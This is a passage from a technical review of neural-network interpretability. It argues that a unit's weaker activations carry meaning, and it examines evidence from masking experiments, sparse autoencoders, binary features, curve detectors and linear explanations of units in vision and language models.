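In ResNet18's lowest range, precision averaged 54%, hit rate 34% and IoU 0.27, which is what chance overlap would produce. The highest range had an average IoU of only 0.09. So the ranges with the best IoU scores have the least informative labels. When the range and the concept are both large, chance alone can produce an IoU of 0.27, far above Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04.

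A second measure has the same problem. La Rosa and colleagues hid everything in each image except the concept assigned to an activation range, then measured how similar the unit's activations in that range were to the originals. Similarity averaged 0.64 for the lowest range, where nearly all the labels are defaults, compared with 0.62 for the middle range and 0.58 for the highest. The middle range's score is therefore weak evidence that its labels are as good as those for the highest range.

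A weak activation that gets a default label could still be good evidence that something is absent, as a low firing rate was in the motor cortex. For example, if a unit is close to zero wherever there is no bus, its lowest range covers almost the whole dataset, and the formula that best fits that range is a list of common colours.

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic. Mu and Andreas had counted 31%, looking only at the top of the range. The newer figure is subjective, as the paper acknowledges, and the counting rule raises it. According to La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, a unit counted as polysemantic if any one of its ranges had a label that mixed unrelated concepts, leaving out default labels. A typical ResNet18 unit has about four ranges with other labels. If each had a 31%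 chance of being mixed, independently of the rest, then

1 − 0.69⁴ ≈ 77%

of units would count. Most of the rise could therefore come from examining more ranges, without the lower ones being any more mixed than the top. Even so, only about 15% of the units responded to related things throughout, so a single name will rarely fit a unit's whole scale.

The boundaries between the ranges are also somewhat arbitrary. K-means set to five groups always returns five, even for a unit whose activations have a single smooth peak. When La Rosa and colleagues used 10 or 15 groups, fewer than about 30% of the labels were new and the rest were repeats. Five ranges seem to be enough to describe how these units change along their scales, but that doesn't mean the units have five distinct states.

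### Removing one range at a time

To test whether the network uses each range, La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations inside it and counted how many predictions changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking any one of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking the top 0.5%, the part that Network Dissection labels, changed 12.9%.

If the network relied only on the strongest activations, removing them should have changed far more predictions than removing the others. It didn't, which is fairly direct evidence against premise 3. Yet removing the top 0.5% changed as many predictions as removing the whole second range, which almost certainly contains many times more activations. A single strong activation therefore matters much more than a single weak one, but the weak ones together have as much effect because there are more of them.

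Weak activations can affect a ResNet's output because the network averages each unit's final map into one number before choosing a class. On a 7 × 7 map, one position at 10 adds as much to that average as twenty positions at 0.5. Masking the twenty weak positions would lower the average as much as masking the strong one, regardless of what the image showed at the weak positions.

For this reason, the test can't show whether the weaker activations carry specific content. Masking the lowest range still changed nearly one prediction in ten, although its labels were no better than those of a random network. This range may serve partly as a steady background that the final layer came to depend on in training. Masking randomly chosen activations with the same total would help separate these explanations. A changed prediction also isn't necessarily worse, since some changes may have corrected mistakes.

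### How much of a unit's effect comes from its top images

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, divided up a unit's effect by image instead of by position on the map. They ablated one unit at a time and measured the effect on each image. The impact of unit k on image x is

I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)) / 2

Here ΔAcc is the accuracy the unit contributes on that image, as a fraction of the network's total accuracy. ΔL is the corresponding difference in loss, as a fraction of the total loss. Loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the right class. A positive impact means the unit helps.

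They then ranked the images by how strongly they activate the unit. Top Impact is the share of the unit's total impact, ignoring signs, that comes from the top fraction β of images:

TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top β of images / Σ |I(x)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β.

Across all units in a ResNet-50, tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the top 15 images, the number that MILAN describes, accounted for an average of 0.26% of a unit's impact on the network. The top 100 (0.2%), the number CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for 1.52%, so more than 98% of the average unit's impact came from images that CLIP-Dissect leaves out. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

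The top 0.2% of images account for 1.52% of the impact, but a top image still matters about 7.6 times as much as an average one. Subtracting neighbouring figures gives the importance of an image in each part of the ranking, relative to an average of 1.

| Images, ranked by activation | All layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 7.6 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.2% to 2% | 4.8 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
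| 2% to 10% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 10% to 50% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Bottom half | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

Oikarinen and Weng write that a neuron's impact is spread quite evenly over all inputs. This is about right for the first layer. But in the last group of layers, where researchers most often look for object detectors, a top image matters about 32 times as much as an image from the bottom half. Someone who can study only 100 images has good reason to choose the top 100, as long as they don't treat those images as a summary of the unit.

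The 1.52% figure is weaker evidence of graded responses than it looks. A perfectly categorical unit that was equally "on" for a tenth of all images and had no effect on the rest would get only 2% of its impact from its top 0.2% of images, which is close to the real average. The figure for the top 10% is better evidence, because it would be 100% for such a unit and was 39% even in the last group of layers. Units A and B from the first example differ in the same way. If a unit's effect is proportional to its activation, the two bus pictures account for 94% of B's effect and 40% of A's. The real averages look more like unit A, although a minority of the thousands of units averaged could behave like B.

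The method probably overstates the importance of the lower images somewhat. Because it ignores signs, thousands of tiny changes in loss can't cancel out, and together they can make up a noticeable share without changing any classifications. The method can also understate the importance of images for which the unit's activation is already zero. Setting the activation to zero changes nothing, so these images get no weight, even though the network may be using the fact that the unit is inactive. Replacing the activation with the unit's average would reveal this.

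The ranking also differs from Network Dissection's. Oikarinen and Weng ranked whole images by the unit's average activation, which puts a picture with one small, intense spot fairly low, even though that spot would pass Network Dissection's threshold. The masking test works on positions, so it is the closer check on Network Dissection, while Top Impact is the closer check on methods that select whole images.

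### Activation ranges in language models

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied the hidden state of language models, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They call each number a neuron. They used texts in labelled classes, such as news articles about world affairs, sport, business, or science and technology, and plotted each neuron's activations separately for each class. The plots were roughly bell-shaped, and in many neurons they were centred on different values for different classes.

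They concluded that a neuron can represent several concepts, each in its own range of activation. If a neuron's activations for a class have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its range for that class is

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

which contains about 98.8% of a normal distribution. They call the method NeuronLens.

To test it, they tried to erase one class at a time from a model. They chose the neurons with the largest average activations for the class, ignoring signs. One version set these neurons to zero for every text, and the other set a neuron to zero only when its activation fell within the range for that class. A good erasure would ruin the model's accuracy on the target class without changing its accuracy on the others. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for GPT-2, with half of its neurons chosen, and for Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model from Meta, with 30% chosen.

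| Model and texts | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia entries | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia entries | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

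Erasing by range did about as much damage to the target as zeroing whole neurons, and less to everything else. It also did less harm to Llama's general language ability. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, was 7.0 before any erasure. Zeroing whole neurons to erase news classes raised it to 12.8, while zeroing only the ranges raised it to 8.0. The advantage also appeared with features from sparse autoencoders. In BERT, a third model, neither method lowered accuracy on the other classes.

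Still, the erasure is far from precise, since it lowers accuracy on Llama's other classes by 48 to 66 points. Some of range masking's advantage over whole-neuron masking also follows from the design. The range contains nearly all of the target class's activations, so both methods zero nearly the same activations for that class. For the other classes, range masking can only zero the same activations or fewer. A stricter comparison would spare an equal number of activations without using the class ranges to choose them.

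How many activations the range spares depends on how far apart the classes are. If two classes have the same standard deviation and their means are d standard deviations apart, the share of the second class that falls in the first one's range is

Φ(2.5 − d) − Φ(−2.5 − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. This comes to 93% when the means are one standard deviation apart, 69% at two and 31% at three. Masking by range therefore spares most of another class only if the means are more than 2.5 standard deviations apart.

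Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between classes as minimal, but the results in their paper's appendix are more mixed. In Llama, between 24% and 42% of the comparisons between two classes showed more than 75% overlap, depending on the texts, and only 4% to 27% showed less than 25%. The classes were better separated in BERT, where 52% to 86% of comparisons showed less than 25% overlap. But the BERT models had been fine-tuned on these classification tasks and Llama had not, so much of BERT's separation may come from training on the same classes used in the test.

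### Separate concepts or one scale

Even well-separated bell curves wouldn't show that a neuron represents separate concepts. The heights of six-, eight- and ten-year-olds form three overlapping bell curves with different means, but height is a single quantity. A neuron that tracked how technical a text is could produce the same pattern. Sports reports would mostly score low, business reports in the middle and articles about microchips high, with some variation inside each class. Each class, plotted separately, would form a bell curve, and erasing the activations in one class's range would partly spare the others, as in the real experiments.

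Some of the paper's examples fit this account better than one of separate concepts. Haider and colleagues associate neuron 2587 in Llama with business. Business articles near the middle of its range concern banks and company earnings, those near the upper edge concern chip designers and database software, and those near the lower edge concern foreign stock exchanges and an army contract. If the range stood only for "business", an article's position within it should be noise, but the subject seems to shift gradually along the scale. The evidence is thin, though, because the team used another language model to pick out the themes and gave it both the class names and the part of the range each text came from.

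A unit could also respond to unrelated things with different strengths, such as an activation of 9 for a windmill and 5 for a closet. Its top images would all show windmills and its middle range would show closets, as with unit 368. But a distant or half-hidden windmill might also produce a 5, so the middle range could contain both. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations describe units roughly this way, as weighted sums of concepts.

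The way that networks pass on activations also counts against private ranges. Whatever the weight, a high value pushes a receiving neuron in the same direction as a middling one, only further. Later layers can respond to a middle band alone, but they need several neurons to do it. For an activation a, the combination

ReLU(a − 2) − 2 ReLU(a − 3) + ReLU(a − 4)

is zero below 2, rises to 1 at a = 3 and returns to zero at 4. A network could learn this, and if it did, the middle range would have a role of its own. The erasure results don't show whether Llama or GPT-2 contains anything like it.

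A better test would use inputs between the classes, as Freedman and colleagues did with their blends of cats and dogs. A series of articles could move in small steps from banking to software. If the neuron represents one quantity, its activation should rise steadily along the series. If it represents two separate concepts, its activation should stay in one range and then jump to the other.

A few dataset classes can't replace such a test, because the number of curves depends on how the dataset is divided. Four kinds of news give four curves, and splitting business into banking and retail would give five without any change in the neuron. The position and width of each curve also depend on which texts represent the class.

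*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measures this dependence in neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. It treats each neuron's response to a construct, such as a "for" loop, as a distribution over a stated population of prompts. A program generates the prompts, varying the names, length and surrounding code at the rates found in real Python files. The program generates the whole set twice, and the difference between the two readings is the unit of noise. When Wilam kept the constructs but changed the proportions of the surrounding features, the readings moved by a median of 2.34 of these units, so changing the mixture of contexts had a larger effect than drawing new prompts from the same mixture.

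Wilam also subtracts the response to the same word in another role, such as "for" inside a comment. News classes have no equivalent control. Business articles differ from sports reports in vocabulary, length and source as well as in subject, and any of these differences could change a curve.

### Near zero, in the middle and below zero

All three sets of experiments count against premise 3, but they don't show that every activation below the threshold has a meaning. In a unit with a ReLU, the weakest positive values mostly match no particular concept, and each image that produces them matters less than an image with a higher activation. From about the second or third of La Rosa's five ranges upwards, most units respond to something the annotations can identify. Thresholding at the top 0.5% keeps only the upper end of this part of the scale.

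An activation above zero is a poor guide to whether the concept is present, as the "central reservation" neuron showed. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports another example, a neuron labelled "snowy mountain" that was active for 95% of matching pictures and 53% of the others. But of the 32 neurons in that study that were active for at least 80% of their matching pictures, 29 were also significantly more active for those pictures than for the rest. For neurons like these, we can learn more about the picture from how strongly the neuron activates than from whether it activates at all.

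None of this later work repeats the masking, ablation or erasure experiments, and newer labelling methods, such as that of Ji and colleagues, still start from the highest activations. *DUNE* (2026) also uses only top activations to separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit, though it acknowledges that a broader range of strengths may capture more of the unit's concepts. La Rosa and colleagues repeated their own labelling on AlexNet, DenseNet161 and VGG-16 and on a second set of annotations, with broadly similar results. The masking and Top Impact figures have weaker support because they come from ResNets, and the largest language model in the main erasure tests has three billion parameters.

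Units whose activations can be negative need different treatment. In DenseNet161, the activations that matched nothing in particular were in the middle of the scale, and the most negative range got default labels as rarely as the most positive one. A threshold at the top of the scale would therefore treat a strongly negative activation, which may have a specific cause, the same as one near zero. Similarly, specific images suppressed many of the macaque neurons that Karantzas and colleagues studied.

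Setting such a unit to zero also doesn't switch it off. Zero is the lowest possible value for a ReLU unit, but it is an ordinary value for a number in a language model's hidden state that runs from −4 to 4, and an "ablation" that moves that number from −3 to zero raises it. Haider and colleagues instead replaced activations with the neuron's average on Wikipedia text. With the encyclopedia classes in Llama, this raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8 when they replaced whole neurons and by 0.4 to 0.7 when they replaced only the activations in the range. Labeling such a unit from examples requires two lists, one of the inputs that push it furthest above its usual level and one of those that push it furthest below.

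## When an on-off description is accurate

Some units may be close to switches, as the most selective concept cells in the human brain seem to be. For a unit like that, a name and a threshold would record nearly everything worth knowing. But a unit can resemble a switch in one way and not in others, so the claim needs three separate tests:

- The gap test: the activations form two separate groups, with few values in between.
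- The label test: the label is right at every activation level that counts as "on".
- The replacement test: replacing each activation by "off" or by one fixed "on" value leaves the network's behaviour nearly unchanged.

A unit passes if any threshold works, not just one set at the top 0.5%. For a unit with a ReLU, the obvious threshold to try is zero.

Two invented units show how the tests can disagree.

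| Image | Unit D | Unit E |
|---|---|---|
| Bus close up | 9 | 8 |
| Bus across the street | 6 | 8 |
| Bus in the distance | 3 | 8 |
| Cradle | 0 | 8 |
| Beach | 0 | 0 |

Unit D passes the label test for "bus", since only buses activate it. It fails the gap test, because buses at other distances would produce the values between 0 and 9. Unit E passes the gap test perfectly, and replacing its activations with 0 or 8 changes nothing. But a cradle also activates it, so it fails the label test.

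Whether unit D passes the replacement test depends on the next layer. Suppose the fixed "on" value is 6, D's average over the three buses. A neuron that computes ReLU(D − 5) outputs 4, 1 and 0 for the three buses, which separates near buses from far ones. After the replacement, it outputs 1 for all three. A neuron that computes ReLU(1 − D) outputs 1 when there is no bus and 0 when there is one, with or without the replacement.

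### Output units and wide layers

The output units of an image classifier are strong candidates, because training assigns each one a class. The last layer gives every class a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With only two classes, the probability of the one that leads by m points is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A lead of 1 point gives the correct class a probability of 73%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. Training pushes this probability towards 1, and beyond a lead of about 5 points the exact score hardly changes it.

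Output units pass the replacement test when someone wants only the most probable class, because marking the highest score "on" and the rest "off" never changes the answer. They fail it when someone needs to know whether the network gave "bus" a probability of 51% or 99%. They pass the label test only to the extent that the classifier is accurate. The cut-off also depends on the other units' scores, so a bus score of 12 is "on" if the tram score is 9 and "off" if the tram score is 15.

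A hidden layer can do well on something like the replacement test even if nobody can say what its individual units detect. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes networks that rebuild a photograph from a classifier's activations. In the late layers FC6 and FC7, giving all the non-zero activations the same size while keeping their signs hardly changed the quality of the rebuilt pictures. Gale's Monarch unit, a poor detector of Monarchs, comes from the same kind of layer. So the pattern of active units can carry most of the information about a picture without any single unit being a good detector.

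That pattern comes from a threshold at zero. With this threshold, a unit that is active for 17% of images, like the AlexNet unit with 718,000 activations, can convey up to 0.66 bits, compared with 0.045 bits with a threshold at the top 0.5%.

Restricting units to on-off values also seems to reduce accuracy less in wide layers with few active units. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) compares networks whose hidden units could output only 0 or 1 during training. This restriction did not reduce classification accuracy in wide layers that allowed only a few active units, but it reduced accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points in layers without that limit. The advantage appeared once the layer had at least 16 times as many units as there were numbers in the input.

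### Neurons that mark a context

Some neurons in language models seem to switch on or off for a whole stretch of text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons that are active almost only in French text, in code written in Go, or in US patent documents. Ablating these neurons made the model much worse at predicting text in the matching context but barely changed its predictions elsewhere. An on-off code suits this kind of information because most texts are either in French or not.

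The label test still reveals exceptions. The French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons stay off inside code comments. As with the ski resort units, ablation can't show whether the network uses the size of the activations, so it doesn't settle the replacement test.

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) measures how well single neurons in Pythia-70M, a small model, distinguish German from English. On 10,000 activations from each language, 229 neurons reached an F1 above 0.85 at some point in training. An F1 of 0.85 could mean a neuron is on for 85% of the German activations and 15% of the English ones. That is good separation, but if German were as rare as Monarchs were in Gale's test, nearly all the neuron's "on" cases would be English.

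For these neurons, "off" can mean a negative activation rather than zero. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) plots activations for the neurons at the top and bottom of its language rankings. The top 1,000 took positive values for text in the target language, while the bottom 1,000 tended to take negative values for other text.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) separates neurons that mark a language by how often they fire from neurons that mark it by a shift in their usual value. For the English neurons in the second group, the average activation on English text was within about half a standard deviation of zero, and the average on other languages was about 1.5 standard deviations from the English average. Setting these neurons to zero therefore has almost no effect on English text,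 but setting them to their average for other languages does have an effect.

Neurons of this kind probably fail the gap test. If the activations for each language form equal bell curves, two curves have separate peaks only when their averages are more than 2 standard deviations apart. At 1.5, they merge into a single peak, and the best threshold, halfway between the averages, would put 23% of activations on the wrong side. The neurons that mark a language by how often they fire are better candidates for an on-off description.

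### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers designed sparse autoencoders partly to find units that deserve a single name. To undo superposition, a sparse autoencoder learns many more features than the layer has neurons and tries to explain each state of the layer with only a few of them. It has two parts. The encoder turns the layer's activations x into feature activations,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

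and the decoder adds up one fixed direction dᵢ per feature, in proportion to how active the feature is:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights w and d and the constants c and b to make x̂ close to x. In the original design it also penalises the sum of the feature activations, which keeps most features at zero on most inputs.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this to a one-layer language model and replaced 512 neurons with 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text. Of the tokens that activated the feature, 81% were in Arabic script. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation exceeded 5.

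Arabic accounts for 25% of the feature's weak activations, about 190 times its share of the training text, so a weak activation is evidence of Arabic. But someone who read every weak activation as "Arabic" would be wrong three times in four. The feature also stayed off for several examples of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature fired instead.

Bricken and colleagues divided the activation range of each feature they sampled into 11 equal intervals. One team member rated how well each interval fit the proposed meaning, without knowing whether it came from a feature or a neuron. Higher intervals fit better than lower ones.

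The size of the activation matters for this model too. A feature changes the score of each possible next token roughly in proportion to its activation, and adding a fixed amount to a token's score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. If an activation of 3 multiplies the odds of an Arabic character by 10, an activation of 6 multiplies them by about 100, so no single "on" value could reproduce both effects.

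*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well the text fitted the feature's label for about 1,000 activations of each of four features. The text fitted well at all the strongest activations and less well at weaker ones. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The four features were chosen for their straightforward meanings, so these results don't show how well a typical feature matches its label.

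Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations. The model might use weak activations to represent low confidence or a related idea, the autoencoder might separate features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong. The researchers aren't very concerned about the weakest activations, because strong ones affect the model's behaviour most. Individually, strong activations do have more effect, but in the ResNet masking experiment the weaker activations together had as much effect as the strong ones.

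The more recent *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested many more features, over 28,000 from more than 600 sparse autoencoders. A language model wrote a label for each feature from its 20 strongest examples, then used only the label to rank three other texts by activation. It got the exact order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The model was small and fairly old, so some of the errors may be due to its limited ability.

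Zhang and Wang also made 80 artificial features and gave each a correct label and a label that swapped the high and middle levels of activation. The correct label scored higher on their ranking test for all 80 features. On scores that measure only whether a feature is on or off, it scored higher for at most 22, because both labels agree about when the feature is on. A label can therefore do well on an on-off score even when it is wrong about the levels of activation.

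### Thresholds built into the autoencoder

Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding weak activations down to zero can make features more specific without much harm to the reconstruction. Two newer designs build a similar cut into the encoder. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of θ = 2, an input of 1.9 becomes 0, while inputs of 2.1 and 8 stay as they are. No activation can fall between 0 and 2, but activations above 2 can still vary continuously.

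TopK keeps the k highest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and three features score 5, 4 and 3, the feature that scores 3 is off. If their scores on another token are 1, 0.5 and 3, the same feature is on, even though its score is still 3. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) describes the possible inputs as divided into regions, each with a fixed set of active features. Inside a region, every active feature varies smoothly with the input, and at a boundary, one active feature replaces another.

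In these designs, a feature therefore turns on abruptly, but its strength is still graded. The designs also don't guarantee that features are rarely active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, including some in Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

The thresholds also belong to the autoencoder, not to the language model, which never used them in training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that when the output of a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features replaced GPT-4's activations, the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. So the graded features already lose a lot before anyone makes them binary.

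### Forcing features to be on or off

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) comes closest to the replacement test. It studies language models trained with most of their weights at zero, which leaves small circuits that people can follow. The experimenters placed a step function at every node of a circuit, limiting each node to two values, and measured how well the circuit still did its task. They chose this test because knowing when a feature is active doesn't explain why it is active to a particular degree.

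Some nodes didn't seem to have just two values, although their meaning was clear. One node in a circuit that counts brackets had three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The values of other nodes grew steadily through the text, which helped the model attend more to recent tokens. A node with three clean levels would pass a version of the gap test with two gaps, but calling it a "list detector" would still leave out the depth of nesting.

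In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained features to be binary from the start. They worked mainly with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a network component's output from its input. Their binary version applies TopK and then sets every surviving activation to 1. When they inserted the trained versions into SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, the binary version harmed the model's predictions more than the continuous one did.

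In exchange, the average binary feature was easier to label. But some binary features were active extremely often, one on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. No continuous feature was active on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they fired, the continuous ones scored slightly better. They suspect the information normally stored in weak activations had moved into these very frequent features, and they don't recommend binary features for most purposes.

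The result was more favourable in a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, where the average F1 for predicting from a label whether a feature was active in a passage was 0.84 for binary features and 0.67 for continuous ones. Weighting by frequency narrowed the gap to 0.70 against 0.67. These figures come from a single training run. The score is probably also biased towards binary features, because it counts a barely active continuous feature as fully "on".

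In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the binary autoencoder's reconstruction error was about 1.3 to 2 times that of a TopK autoencoder across five layers of two Llama models. An ordinary ReLU autoencoder did far better still in some layers, with an error more than 1,000 times smaller in one. These results are less even than the paper's claim that its binary features reconstruct a layer about as well as continuous ones.

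They also tried giving each feature more than one bit, which allows it more than two levels.

| Bits per feature | Levels | Reconstruction error, Llama 3.2-1B, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 |

Using four levels instead of two gave three-quarters of the improvement that sixteen levels gave, so these features apparently need some grading, but not much. Cho and colleagues add that their binary autoencoder may split a continuous property such as colour into several on-off features, much as units that each respond to a narrow range can together cover a scale.

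Training binary features is a different test from replacing the activations of existing features with binary values. A binary autoencoder can learn new features that work well with only two values, so its success wouldn't prove that the existing features were on-off, nor would its failure prove that none of them were.

### Curve detectors

A unit's label can be accurate even if the unit doesn't act as an on-off switch. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Each responds most to curves of one orientation and progressively less as the curve turns away from it. Unit 3b:379, the paper's main example, is active in 11% of cases. Its positive activations follow an exponential distribution, in which higher values become steadily rarer, so no gap separates weak activations from strong ones.

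Nick Cammarata checked the label across the whole range of activations by sorting more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He had sampled equal numbers of images from each level of activation, including negative values from before the ReLU. The strongest activations came from clear curves of the right orientation, and weak positive ones came from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or broken by an angle. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative from curves facing another way. The negative values were therefore informative too, although the ReLU sets them all to zero.

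Many of the images that activated the unit most showed clocks, so the team could have mistaken it for a clock detector had they looked only at those images. They ruled this out with simple line drawings of curves, which raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the drawings' colour or brightness made little difference. The response grew as the team gradually rounded a sharp angle into an arc.

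The case is least certain for weak activations. Strong activations are so rare that most of the images the labeller would have classed as curves activate the unit weakly or not at all, partly because of labelling errors. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each image by its activation, so that 100 images at an activation of 1 count as much as one image at 100. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the unit's total activation. Some of the remaining 45% came from images with subtle curves that the labeller had missed. The team found these curves by tracing what had activated the unit.

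The ten units left gaps between their preferred orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that fill some of these gaps, and these features also have graded tuning curves.

We can use the exponential distribution to estimate what an on-off version of 3b:379 would lose if it replaced each activation with the average above or below a cut. A cut at zero would keep 47% of the variance in the unit's activations, a cut at the top 0.5% would keep 38%, and the best cut, near the top 4%, would keep 72%. The top 0.5% also holds only 19% of the unit's total activation, so most of the unit's output comes from the imperfect and partly turned curves that this threshold counts as "off".

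## Descriptions that use the whole activation range

A threshold made units A and B from the first example identical, although only B responds to buses alone. A description can keep them apart by giving the amount that each concept adds to the activation. If the buses, tram, lorry and van all count as large vehicles, the best fits to the ten images are roughly

A ≈ 1.3 + 5.2 × (large vehicle) + 2.4 × (bus)

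B ≈ 0.1 + 0.2 × (large vehicle) + 8.6 × (bus)

where each concept counts as 1 if the image shows it and as 0 if it doesn't. The formula for A accounts for 88% of the variance in its activations, compared with 44% for "bus" alone.

### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng call a formula of this kind a linear explanation. It replaces the ones and zeros with the probability that image x shows each concept:

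s(x) = constant + Σ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x)

The probabilities can come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, matches images with text. Oikarinen and Weng first calibrated SigLIP on labelled photographs so that its scores behave like probabilities.

The fitting has two steps. Let q be the unit's activations on the training images and P the table of concept probabilities. The first step finds the weights w that minimise

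‖wᵀP − q‖² + λ(0.005‖w‖₂² + 0.99‖w‖₁)

The first term is the squared prediction error over all the images, including those that barely activate the unit. The other terms penalise large weights, and the ‖w‖₁ term, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes most of them to exactly zero.

This step alone didn't reliably cut the list to about five concepts, so a greedy search follows. It tries adding each of the ten highest-weighted concepts to the description and keeps the one that most improves the prediction. The search stops at ten concepts, or when no addition raises the correlation on a separate set of images by at least 0.02. It takes about 4 seconds per unit, after a one-time half hour of processing the images with SigLIP.

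The formula describing unit 136 in ResNet-50 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Oikarinen and Weng divided the unit's activation range into eight equal intervals and plotted which classes appeared in each. Snow and skiing filled the highest intervals, while dog-like animals, which earlier methods had missed, were common in lower ones.

Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the unit has two distinct roles. But many photographs of sled dogs show snow, so the weaker response to dogs could partly be a response to the snow. Testing the unit on photographs of the same breeds on grass would help to separate the response to dogs from the response to snow.

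A weighted sum can't describe a unit that responds to dogs only when there is also snow, because that requires multiplying the two probabilities. The same is true of the neuron that fired only when both cues were white. The method also ignores where in the picture the unit responds, which matters more in early layers, whose units respond to small details.

### Predicting activations from a description

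Someone who has seen only a unit's description can test it by predicting the unit's activations on new inputs. Bills and colleagues introduced this test, called simulation scoring, to evaluate explanations of GPT-2 neurons. GPT-4 read the five excerpts that activated a neuron most and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of five to ten other excerpts. The score is based on the correlation between predicted and real activations.

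The result depends heavily on which excerpts the test uses. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the standard choice mixes top-activating excerpts with random ones. This makes the score less noisy with little compute, but also biases it. For unit A, the label "bus" correlates with activation at 0.66 across all ten images. The correlation rises to 0.96 if we test only on the two buses, the family car and the dog, because this leaves out the tram, lorry and van, which the label gets wrong.

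Oikarinen and Weng avoided this bias by scoring descriptions on 10,000 randomly chosen, held-out ImageNet photographs. They used a larger SigLIP model to predict each unit's activations from its description. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, linear explanations based on SigLIP reached an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN. When they used CLIP to predict activations instead, linear explanations fell to 0.30 and CLIP-Dissect to 0.17, so part of the lead came from using related models to write and test the descriptions. A correlation of 0.38 still leaves about 86% of the variance unexplained.

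They also put the predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones and measured how much its loss changed on each image:

ablation score = 1 − (total change with predicted activations) / (total change with the unit's mean activation)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the mean every time scores 0. Linear explanations averaged 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect 0.022. These scores look dismal next to the correlations, but much of the difference is a matter of scale. If the change in loss is proportional to the error in the activation, a description with correlation r should have an ablation score of about

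1 − √(1 − r²)

For the linear explanations, a correlation of r = 0.377 gives a predicted ablation score of 0.074, almost exactly the measured value. A score of 0.5 would require a correlation of 0.87.

For features from sparse autoencoders, EleutherAI uses a simpler test called detection. A language model reads the description and judges which passages activate the feature. The activating passages come from each decile of the activation distribution, so the test isn't biased towards the strongest activations, but the model only judges whether the feature is on or off.

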